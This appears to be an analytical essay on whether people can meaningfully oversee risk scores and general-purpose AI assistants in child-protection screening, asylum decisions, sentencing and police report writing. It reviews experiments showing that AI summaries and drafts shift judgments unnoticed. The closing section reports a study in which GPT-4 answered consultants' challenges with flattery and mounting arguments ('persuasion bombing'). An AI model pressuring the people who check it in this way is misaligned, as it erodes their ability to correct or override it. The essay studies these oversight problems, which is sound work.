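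Green sees a deeper problem in asking people to check a tool that an agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But if judges may use a score only when it doesn't change the sentence, they have little reason to use it.

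In Green's view, these policies also do harm by making poor tools seem safe and by shifting blame for the choices of vendors and agency leaders onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The most important human choice would then come before the tool is used on any case. Such early choices can matter a great deal, as in Pennsylvania, where the commission took the score off the form before any judge could accept or reject it.

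Green's evidence supports "often cannot" better than "cannot". Green acknowledges that workers in Allegheny County caught many of the tool's errors, and the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on their tool. Both groups had useful information that the tool lacked, unlike a person who checks a prediction using the same data. One promising remedy Green mentions is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. According to Cheng and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners already worked this way. A preliminary decision may not help much if people then feel pressure to abandon it, as the screener who felt obliged to recommend an investigation did.

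### Why researchers could still isolate a score

The older studies are still useful despite this. In Dane County, police officers, lawyers and the judge's own habits all influenced the outcome, but chance decided whether the judge saw the printout, so these influences should have been about the same, on average, in cases with and without it. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference in decisions to the printout without identifying everyone who had discretion. They only needed to know when the tool entered the case and what the outcome was.

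Cheng and colleagues measured something similar without an experiment. They compared the Allegheny staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose score was 15 or higher. The policy would have led to investigations for 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. The actual figures were about 62% and 53%, so the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 20. Screeners, supervisors and helpful colleagues may all have contributed to the difference. The data show how far the office as a whole departed from the scores, but not how much each group contributed.

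This comparison doesn't measure the tool's effect. The gap was about 11 points before the county introduced the tool, so the tool may have changed the actual gap very little. Other things may also have changed in the meantime.

A common score also makes it possible to compare workers. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than did those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Whether a worker overrides a particular score may therefore depend partly on how they learned the job.

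The method works less well if people change their behaviour before the score appears. Allegheny's screeners guessed what a score would be, sometimes as a game, and at least one chose entries with the result in mind. If researchers had hidden the scores in a random half of cases, the screeners might still have written every report with the tool in mind. The comparison would have measured the effect of seeing the score but not of expecting it. Dane County had less of this problem because the judge didn't prepare the inputs.

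### Differences of degree and of kind

Much of what seems new about general-purpose assistants was already true of scores. Several people shared the discretion. Workers' entries affected the score, and workers could run the tool again. At least one worker misjudged the tool's influence on them, and managers' expectations affected whether people agreed with the score. Assistants differ from scores in degree. An assistant can take part in more stages of the work, so it will probably give people more of these small choices and make its influence harder to notice.

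A score differs in kind from an assistant's work because a researcher can remove the score and leave the rest of the case unchanged. Without the printout, the Dane County judge still had the same police statement and the same possible orders. If an assistant had summarised the statement, listed the options and drafted the order, removing its work would change the material in front of the judge, and somebody would have to prepare a replacement. A court could still choose at random which cases the assistant helped to prepare and compare the results. That would measure the overall effect of the assistant's work, but it could not separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the draft. It would give an override rate only if the assistant also made a definite recommendation.

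This difference depends more on how people use the software than on the software itself. If a court asked a language model the same fixed question in every case and printed a one-word answer, that answer would be much like a score. People also did work like an assistant's before AI assistants existed. When a Pennsylvania probation officer selects the facts for a report and recommends a sentence, a judge who follows the recommendation may be responding to the advice, the choice of facts, or both. Studies of scores could largely avoid this problem because the scoring tool did not write the rest of the file.

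## Where in a piece of work does a general-purpose assistant enter?

An assistant can write much of the file that a person later decides on, and it can also help before and after that. Two older models of decision-making divide the work into steps small enough to show where the assistant enters.

Simon (1960), in *The new science of management decision*, divided a decision into three phases: intelligence (noticing a problem and gathering information about it), design (working out possible courses of action), and choice (picking one). UBS's *Stages of decision making* notes that Simon treated these phases as interlinked, so a manager who dislikes every option might go back for more information. Accounts of Simon's model differ over what follows the choice. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, give review as the fourth phase, while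 the University of Houston's *Stages of Decision Making* lists implementation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a model for deciding which parts of a job to automate. It has four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out.

The two models mostly correspond, since acquiring and analysing information both belong to Simon's intelligence phase. But Simon treats devising options as a separate phase, while Parasuraman and colleagues group it with choosing. Separating the two is useful when considering discretion, because a person can be entirely free to choose from a list that someone else wrote.

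A risk score enters mainly at the early stages of a case. Allegheny County's tool acquires and analyses information by turning records the county already holds into a prediction. Its mandatory flag also recommends a decision. The tool doesn't generate options, because the law and the agency's procedures have already fixed them, and it doesn't carry out the decision. A general-purpose assistant can enter at every stage of the same case, and the person's requests largely determine which stages it does enter.

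### One referral, handled twice

Suppose a teacher calls a child-protection hotline about a six-year-old boy who has come to school hungry for two weeks and says he spends his evenings alone. Under Massachusetts' *Protective Intake Policy* (2026), the screener gathers information from the caller, then from other sources, and makes the screening decision after any team meeting or clinical review the policy requires.

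In the first version of the story, the agency uses a risk score. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), recommends predictive tools of this kind, partly because they use information already in the case-management system, which saves staff from filling in a long risk questionnaire. The screener questions the teacher, reads the family's file, and enters the people involved and the allegations. The tool returns a score of 14 out of 20, and she decides whether to investigate.

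She can object to the tool's work at two points: the score and the data behind it. To reject the score sensibly, she needs to know something it leaves out, such as the teacher's remark that the boy's mother has just started working nights. She knows this because she took the call. If the system has matched the boy to the wrong family, she can correct the match, provided she can find out which records the tool used. She does everything else herself, including deciding what to ask, what to read, which responses to consider and what reasons to write down.

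In the second version, the same teacher calls about the same boy, but the screener has an assistant instead of a score. The assistant summarises the call and the file, suggests further questions, and lists possible responses. The screener chooses one, and the assistant then drafts the rationale and opens the case.

| The assistant | Stage in the two models | The screener could | To do so, she would need to know |
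|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the call | Intelligence; analysing information | Correct the summary or add a remark | What the teacher said |
| Summarises the file | Intelligence; acquiring and analysing information | Correct the summary or add a missing event | What the file contains |
| Suggests questions | Intelligence; acquiring information | Ask something else | Which facts would change her decision |
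| Lists responses | Design; selecting a decision | Add a response or reject those listed | What the law and the agency allow, and what help is available locally |
| Drafts the rationale | After the choice; carrying it out | Replace reasons that are not hers | Why she chose as she did |
| Opens the case | After the choice; carrying it out | Stop or change the entry | What the assistant will record and whom it will notify |

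The screener now has six chances to override instead of two, but she is well placed to use only some of them. She heard the call, so she will probably notice a mistake in its summary. If she asked for a summary of the file because she had no time to read it, she can question a sentence that looks odd but has no way to notice that something was left out.

A gap at one stage can also carry over to the next. Say the file mentions a grandmother who lives two streets away and looked after the boy last year. If the assistant leaves her out of its summary and then works from that summary, it will probably suggest no questions about her and list no response that involves her. The rationale won't mention her either. The four outputs will agree with one another because of a single omission, and the screener may find that agreement reassuring.

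This version is invented, but social workers already use tools for much of it. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, says they use them to summarise meetings and assessments, generate follow-up actions, and retrieve information from case-management systems.

### A free choice from a short list

Suppose the assistant lists three responses to the teacher's call: close the report (A), open a full investigation (B), or refer the family to a voluntary support service (C). The screener thinks A is too little and B too much, so she picks C. If she had read about the grandmother, she would have preferred to send a field worker to talk to the grandmother before deciding anything else (D).

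In the log, the screener rejected two of the assistant's three suggestions. If the assistant had recommended A, the case would count as an override, even though the assistant changed the outcome from D to C. If this happened in 100 cases, the override rate would be 100%, and the assistant would have changed every outcome.

Nobody put pressure on the screener, and she made no mistake in comparing the options she had. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone who works out which of the available courses of action ranks highest on a scale of preferences. The screener did that with A, B and C, so her choice was rational by this standard. But the standard takes the list of options as given, so it can't be used to find faults in the list.

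A score could have influenced her too, for instance by making an investigation look more urgent. But it would not have removed the grandmother from the file or D from the responses she might think of. She would still have had to read the file herself, where she would have learned about the grandmother.

People were losing good options in this way long before they had AI assistants. *Design in the Decision-Making Process* (Alexander, 1982) examines how organisations developed alternatives in three cases: American policy on Vietnam in the 1960s, the choice of a site for a third London airport, and a university system's response to budget cuts. The London commission found 78 feasible sites and cut them to a shortlist of five before applying sophisticated cost-benefit analysis. The university committee produced 29 proposals in a two-day brainstorming session but had to drop those that would have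 raised new revenue, because its instructions were to find savings.

Alexander concluded that in all three cases early, informal narrowing removed what seem in hindsight to have been the best choices. Three cases can't show how often this happens, and rejected options are easy to admire in hindsight. Still, the study suggests that it is fairer to compare the assistant's list with the one the screener would have made herself, perhaps at the end of a long shift. Her list could be worse, and the assistant might equally have suggested a good response that she had never considered.

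The omission also does harm only if the screener doesn't think of D on her own. An experienced screener might ask about relatives out of habit, whatever the summary contains. We would need experiments to learn whether people keep looking once they have a list, since the log of rejected suggestions can't show this.

### Does reviewing an analysis mean redoing it?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review was workable for scores but doesn't carry over to much of what assistants do. Their argument is conceptual and mainly about policing in the United Kingdom.

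When a tool produces a score, they say, it performs a defined task with a known accuracy, while the person adds context, weighs the tool's strengths and weaknesses, and takes responsibility. The person only has to check whether the result makes sense given everything else they know, not how the tool reached it.

An assistant that writes an analysis is doing the person's own job. To find an error in the analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct one or work it out. If the reviewer already knows it, the assistant's work was redundant; otherwise, checking properly means repeating the work the assistant was supposed to save. An agency therefore can't have both the full time saving and meaningful review.

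Relins and Birks add that an analysis may mislead without containing a false statement, by leaving out relevant evidence or giving it too much weight. Reading the assistant's explanation doesn't solve this, since a language model can produce a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for particular policing tasks.

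Their account slightly overstates how well people oversee scores, since people often do that badly too. Those who did improve on a score had information of their own, which seems to matter more here than the type of software. The screener has such information when she reviews the summary of a call she took, but not when she reviews the summary of a file she hasn't read.

Relins and Birks also overlook that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Suppose the summary includes a statement that the agency investigated the family in March 2024, with a link to the page. The screener can confirm this in seconds without reading the rest of the file. She can't confirm as easily that nothing important is missing, because she would have to read the whole file. Relins and Birks are therefore too pessimistic about false statements but mostly right about omissions, and the screener lost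 option D because of an omission.

One reply is that an agency needn't repeat all the work, because it can check a sample. Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 referrals a month and a careful reading of each file takes half an hour. Checking every summary would take 500 hours, while checking 60 would take 30. If 5% of summaries omit something serious, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is

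1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

By checking 6% of the summaries, the agency would very probably learn that it has a problem. But about 47 of the 940 unchecked summaries would have a serious omission, and the screeners handling those cases wouldn't know. Spot checks can give a manager good grounds to fix or withdraw the assistant, but they don't help the screener decide about the hungry boy. If the agency relied on them, the power to reject the assistant's work would in effect move from the screener handling the case to the person reviewing the sample.

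Sampling also requires a definition of a serious omission. Relins and Birks argue that most open-ended output has no agreed standard of success. An agency could probably write a rough standard for file summaries, such as requiring them to include every earlier report, every adult in the home and any court order. A standard for emphasis or tone would be harder to write. The agency would also need to repeat the sampling whenever the supplier changed the model, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

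Screeners could instead read the full file only when a mistake would be especially harmful, for example before closing a report. This seems sensible, although Relins and Birks point out that the stakes of a document are hard to know in advance. An incident summary may look routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

The other reply is to confine the assistant to one task. The agency could let it write call summaries, which screeners can check from memory, and leave the files, the options and the rationale to people. Relins and Birks deny that this makes the assistant a narrow tool. They argue that it must be classified by "the model, not the wrapper", because bias, fluent justification and open-ended output come with the model whatever product a supplier builds around it.

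That is a good reason to test a call summariser as a language model rather than as a score, but a weaker reason to think that confinement has no effect on discretion. Even when the model is the same, the product affects how much people delegate, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). People can use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in an ordinary chat, in Cowork, or in Claude Code, where it does longer pieces of work with less back-and-forth. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Among conversations that used its Sonnet model, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. When people wanted a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

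People choose which product to use, so some of the difference may come from users who already wanted to delegate more. But the product's design probably matters too, and an agency can control that. The agency could even restrict the output to a few fixed answers, which researchers could then compare with known outcomes, much as they do for a score. The rule Relins and Birks propose would still treat such a product as general-purpose AI, which seems too strict where accuracy is the main concern.

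A more practical difficulty is keeping the assistant to one task. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* describes research on transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, based on 39 interviews. Agencies had bought the tools to record meetings, but social workers were also using them to draft case notes and statutory assessments, including the analysis. Statutory assessments are the formal documents in which a council sets out a person's needs.

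The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, which quotes the same research, reports that the social workers took full responsibility for these tools but differed considerably in what they thought a "human in the loop" meant. Parker (2026), in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?*, warns of serious consequences if people don't review the outputs properly. For confinement to work, an agency would therefore have to say what the tool may write and what a review involves, and then check that staff keep to both.

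### Which stages people hand over at work

Workplace usage data suggest that people mostly ask assistants for information and wording. They seem to ask for options less often, and the data contain little evidence about how often they let the assistant choose.

The largest study is of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can draw on a company's own files and emails. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. Requests for information and requests to refine existing content made up almost 60% of the prompts, and editing text alone accounted for nearly a quarter. Summarising, ideas and planning, and meetings together made up only about 7%. However, the study reports more use for decision-making and problem-solving than in ChatGPT.

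These figures probably understate summarising, because they leave out features inside other programs, such as the one that summarises an email thread in Outlook. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how people detect errors in AI answers, observes that such workplace tools often supply the first interpretation of information that people rely on. The share of prompts spent on a task is also a poor guide to how much that task influences a decision. A screener who asked for one summary of a file and then asked 20 times for shorter sentences would appear to use the assistant almost entirely for editing, although the summary could have decided the case.

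The assistant may also enter stages where nobody asked for its help. In a separate sample of 105,000 conversations, Counts and colleagues found that the user's goal involved an average of 1.68 work activities, while Copilot performed 3.26. *Working with AI* (2025), an earlier study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found no overlap between the user's activities and the assistant's in 40% of conversations. This need not mean that the assistant did the wrong thing. If someone wants to repair a printer and the assistant explains how, the person's activity is repairing and the assistant's is explaining. Still, a screener who asks for help tidying her notes might also get a list of next steps. A record of her requests would place the assistant only at the writing stage, even though it had also begun to devise options.

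In Anthropic's data on chat and Cowork, a fifth of work conversations produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% a draft email, and 6% an analysis or summary. These categories don't correspond neatly to stages of work, because a report might contain the minutes of a meeting or a recommendation to close a school.

Surveys and interviews show more use of AI for generating options than counts of prompts do. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), product managers, who decide what a software team should build, mostly reported using AI for documents and writing, but 35% used it to brainstorm and 22% for user research or data analysis. The brainstorming figure looks much higher than Microsoft's figure for ideas and planning partly because someone who brainstorms with an assistant once a month counts fully in a survey but adds little to a count of prompts.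 An occasional session might still determine what the team works on for the next year.

The people interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) used generative AI to summarise unfamiliar topics, brainstorm, and draft legal correspondence and insurance authorisations. They reviewed the legal drafts and verified the information in them. A lawyer can do this fairly well because they are trained to write such letters unaided. Summaries of unfamiliar topics are much closer to the problem Relins and Birks describe, since the reader wants the summary because they don't know the subject.

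People also differ in how much of a task they hand over at once. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 52% of work on the Claude website was "augmented", or done by the person and Claude together, down from 57% a year earlier. The rest was automated, as when someone asks for a translation and takes the result. A person who works through a task with an assistant has several chances to reject something, while someone who hands over the whole task has only one, at the end, unless they put their conditions into the instruction.

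None of these figures show whether people had ideas of their own before they asked. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, comes closer by separating requests to generate new options from requests to develop, evaluate or write up an existing one, and counting them by stage of the work. The same coding would be useful for child-protection referrals, because the effect of asking for options depends on when the screener asks. If she had read the file and written down her own options first, D would already have been on her list, and the assistant could only have added to it.

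## Do summaries, option lists and drafts change the final judgment?

The screener who never learned about the grandmother is invented, so she can only illustrate how an assistant might change a decision. Experiments offer some evidence on whether summaries, suggested ideas and drafts change what people conclude, even when they contain no recommendation. Mostly, people's views move modestly towards the AI's text, and people rarely notice. But nearly all of these experiments measured opinions. A trial with real asylum cases found no change in the quality of decisions, although by design it excluded the cases in which a change was most likely.

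### Summaries

A summary can influence people without telling them anything new. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. About 400 people saw only the results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary, which a language model had written from the same results with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

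Participants then rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as "bad" to "good". People who saw a summary of benefits rated it 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and people who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so two people in the same group would usually differ by much more.

The effect on people's intentions was less consistent. Xu and colleagues report that the summaries changed both intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, and support for policies, such as restricting its sale. However, their main test combined summaries of harms with summaries of benefits. Separately, the harm summaries moved both measures by about a third of a point, while the benefit summaries moved intentions by 0.15 points and policy support by 0.06, which could be chance.

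Everyone in this experiment had all twelve results on the page, and people spent about as long on that page with a summary as without one. The difference in their views must therefore have come from what the summary selected and emphasised. Relins and Birks warned that an analysis could mislead in this way without containing a false statement, and this experiment is fairly direct evidence that it can. The summaries were extreme, though, and an agency that tested its assistant would probably notice if it reported only one side of every file. Participants also had no decision to make, couldn't click on the results, and typically finished the study in under five minutes.

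The timing of the summary also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four Amazon products that they imagined buying for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading whichever of these they had not yet seen. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries by hand so that each product had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

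On average, a summary moved people's attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that the shift was about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had expected them to side with the summary.

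People who saw the original material often corrected their first impression, which is encouraging for human oversight. But the experiment gave everyone the reviews. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it. A screener who asks for a summary because she has no time to read the file would not see the material that could correct her first impression.

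The participants also seem to have underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. After each product, they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating further. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Someone can be swayed by a summary and still be right that the reviews were more helpful, so the 28% probably overstates how often people misjudged themselves. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when people say an AI tool did not influence them.

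### The asylum trial

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, relied partly on statements of that kind when it tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff in two units logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it during 2024. The tool did not recommend a decision, and staff were supposed to use it as an aid within their usual process.

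Staff who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it. The decision-makers evidently read more than the summary, and most of them probably still read much of the transcript.

The Home Office then checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group. Similar proportions passed, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The research note gives neither the pass rates nor the sample size, so it is hard to know how large an effect the check could have missed. A quality check may also be the wrong test of influence, because two officials could presumably reach different conclusions about a difficult claim and both give reasons good enough to pass.

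A more serious problem is that specialists read every summary before the decision-makers did. The specialists removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The trial therefore shows how decision-makers acted when an expert had already approved the summary, but not how often they would have noticed a faulty one. An agency needs to know this if it relies on decision-makers to override the tool.

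The specialists' work also affects the time saved. In 1,000 cases, decision-makers would save about 383 hours, but about 90 of the summaries would be faulty. The figure of 23 minutes saved per case comes from the decision-makers' own logs, so it appears to leave out the time specialists spent checking. If the Home Office kept those checks, each would have to take less than 23 minutes for the summaries to save time overall. Someone might be able to check particular claims against the transcript in that time, but searching 50 pages for anything the summary left out would be difficult.

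Of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries, none thought the tool had influenced their decisions. They may well have been right, since they had the transcript and were trained to assess it. But the shoppers' rankings suggest that people are not very good at judging whether a tool has influenced them. In a staff survey with 26 responses, only 42% said the summaries contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made them slower to check.

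The government had planned a full roll-out for early 2026, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. It had not happened by April, according to Norris's later answer, also headed *Asylum* (2026). A related tool that searches and summarises policy on the countries people have fled is already open to all asylum decision-makers. The Home Office found that it saved 37 minutes per case, again with no apparent change in quality. Outsiders may have to take these findings largely on trust, because the UK's information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the department could withhold requested information about the evaluation.

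### Lists of options

Some of the most detailed evidence on how AI affects the ideas people consider comes from studies of writing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side. Those participants were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

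In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) went back to 1,291 of these writing sessions to see where the ideas had come from. The assistant had suggested a continuation whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness or access to news. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were about four times as high as when they saw none. When the researchers left out text accepted from the AI, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

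Suppose 20% of writers would cover a topic without seeing a suggestion about it. Odds four times as high would raise that share to 50%, and odds 1.65 times as high would raise it to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because what people write also affects what it suggests. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since people were randomly assigned the critical assistant, the favourable one or no AI. Compared with people without AI, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

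Bhat and colleagues also found that people with AI covered a narrower range of topics. They mapped sentences so that those with similar meanings appear close together. Sentences from people without AI are spread across the map, while those from each AI group cluster on one side. This is suggestive, but the map shows whole groups, so it doesn't show how many ideas each person considered. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, so in that case the assistant added ideas.

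If an assistant suggests the same three ideas to a hundred people, each person may consider more ideas than before while the group considers fewer. This could weaken an informal safeguard in agencies, which is discussing difficult cases with colleagues, as Allegheny County's screeners did. A colleague who has seen the same list is less likely to suggest something that isn't on it.

Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, and played back each person's writing session so they could explain their thinking. Two who disagreed with a suggestion said it made them want to argue against it, so the assistant had still chosen the topic. Another was sure that the AI had not influenced them, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Most felt in control because they could change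 or delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. For the same reason, the child-protection screener could choose freely from her list and still miss the best response.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment that is closer to a decision at work. MBA students imagined managing Amazon delivery drivers who had been switching off an app that tracked their driving. The drivers found the app intrusive and sometimes unfair. The researchers told some students to consult ChatGPT and others to rely on their own reflections and experience. Every student then wrote three solutions in their own words.

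Students who had consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose solutions based on control, such as punishing drivers, installing more cameras or encouraging drivers to report one another. The other students more often proposed listening to the drivers, negotiating with them or reconsidering their workloads. The researchers also read the ChatGPT conversations and found that students still favoured control even when ChatGPT had suggested more humane solutions. They concluded that using the technology may itself put people in a more detached frame of mind.

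If this explanation is right, an agency could not solve the problem by checking that an assistant's list of options is balanced. But the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Students who had to describe the problem to ChatGPT may have described it as drivers breaking a rule, and the answers may have followed from that. Telling the other students to draw on their own experience may have made them more sympathetic to the drivers. A third group that consulted a colleague or a search engine would have helped separate these possibilities. Everyone had to give exactly three solutions, so the result is about the kind of solution people proposed, not how many they considered.

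One experiment suggests that a language model's fluent text is not necessarily more persuasive than a narrow tool's output. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with an AI recommender. Their choices moved in the direction of the AI's bias, whether it reinforced gender stereotypes or challenged them. The effect was about as large when the recommendations came with no explanation as when ChatGPT-written character descriptions explained them.

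### Drafts

Studies of narrow tools generally assume that advice a person rejects has had no effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed, which would be the switch fraction. On that assumption, the advice would have had no effect in the other 67%.

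That assumption looks doubtful for drafts. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In one, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, while others could press the tab key to accept AI suggestions of about 24 words at a time, all favouring the tests. Afterwards, those who had received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who had written alone.

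About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. By the usual measure, they overrode the assistant every time, but it still seems to have influenced them.

People chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none might have differed from the others to begin with. This probably makes the finding stronger, because people who disagreed with the AI would have been more likely to reject all its suggestions. If reading the suggestions had no effect, those who accepted none should have ended up further from the AI's position than people who wrote alone, but they ended up closer. However, some of them may have preferred their own wording or retyped an idea they liked.

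Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing without assistance. Their opinions shifted less than those of people who received the suggestions while writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that the suggestions shift opinions partly by leading people to include biased views in their own text. Drafting may therefore affect a decision even at a late stage. For example, an official who asks an assistant to write up the reasons for a tentative conclusion may become more convinced of it while editing them.

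In the other experiment, researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so they could see how far each person moved. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI assistant again shifted towards its position, while those of people without it did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

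About three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That seems sensible, although the experiments did not test it.

Nobody yet knows how long these shifts last, because the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task. The papers are also not fully independent. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on both the autocomplete experiments and *Reactive Writers*, which reuses data from Jakesch's 2023 experiment. All of these studies used deliberately biased assistants that interrupted people while they were still deciding what to say. Someone who asks for a complete draft after reaching a conclusion may respond differently.

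### How police officers edit AI drafts

Police reports are a good place to look for such differences because officers edit AI drafts about events they have seen. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that these reports also affect charges, plea bargains and whether a judge detains someone before trial. The Utah bail judges, for instance, decided partly on a short statement from the arresting officer. If an assistant had drafted that statement, the assistant would have influenced the judge through the version the officer submitted, whether or not the officer had edited it.

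The most studied product is Axon's Draft One, which writes a report from the audio of an officer's body camera but doesn't use the video. According to the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, the officer chooses the type of incident, reviews the draft, fills in bracketed gaps and makes any other changes. The officer then signs to confirm that the report is accurate. The brackets are meant to make officers add what they know, but the digital rights group EFF points out that officers can quickly delete them.

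It is hard to find out how much officers change the drafts. In July 2025, EFF concluded that Axon's design of Draft One prevented both police chiefs and independent researchers from meaningfully auditing its use. The time officers spend gives an indirect clue. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, reported on a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department, which found that officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than officers without it. Police in Anchorage also found that reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved. Their deputy chief, quoted by EFF, said that officers had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud.

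These findings suggest that at least some officers edit carefully, since signing a draft unread should be quicker than writing a report. But Ian Adams, who led the New Hampshire trial, said he could not yet explain why officers saved no time and warned against reading too much into one outcome at one agency.

Careful editing may still leave a report worse than one the officer wrote alone. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes these tools, describes a later study, co-authored by Adams, in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers had an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports. They could not tell which reports were AI-assisted and saw no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

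This is surprising, because the officer who edits the draft was at the scene and should be able to correct it from memory. But the evidence isn't strong. The reviewers rated five qualities, and the result for accuracy had a p-value of 0.038. If there were no real differences and the five ratings were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The reviewers also judged how accurate a report seemed rather than comparing it with what happened. Repeating the study with the video available would be worthwhile.

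### Arguing with the assistant

A judge can disagree with a risk score but can't argue with it, whereas people often challenge a general-purpose assistant's answer before deciding whether to accept it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers examined all 4,339 prompts the consultants wrote.

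When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more figures and arguments for it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances about its care and openness, but kept the same conclusion. With further questions, it used a wider mix of these tactics. Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing", and argue that asking a person to check an AI's answer can create a new problem, because checking prompts the AI to persuade them.

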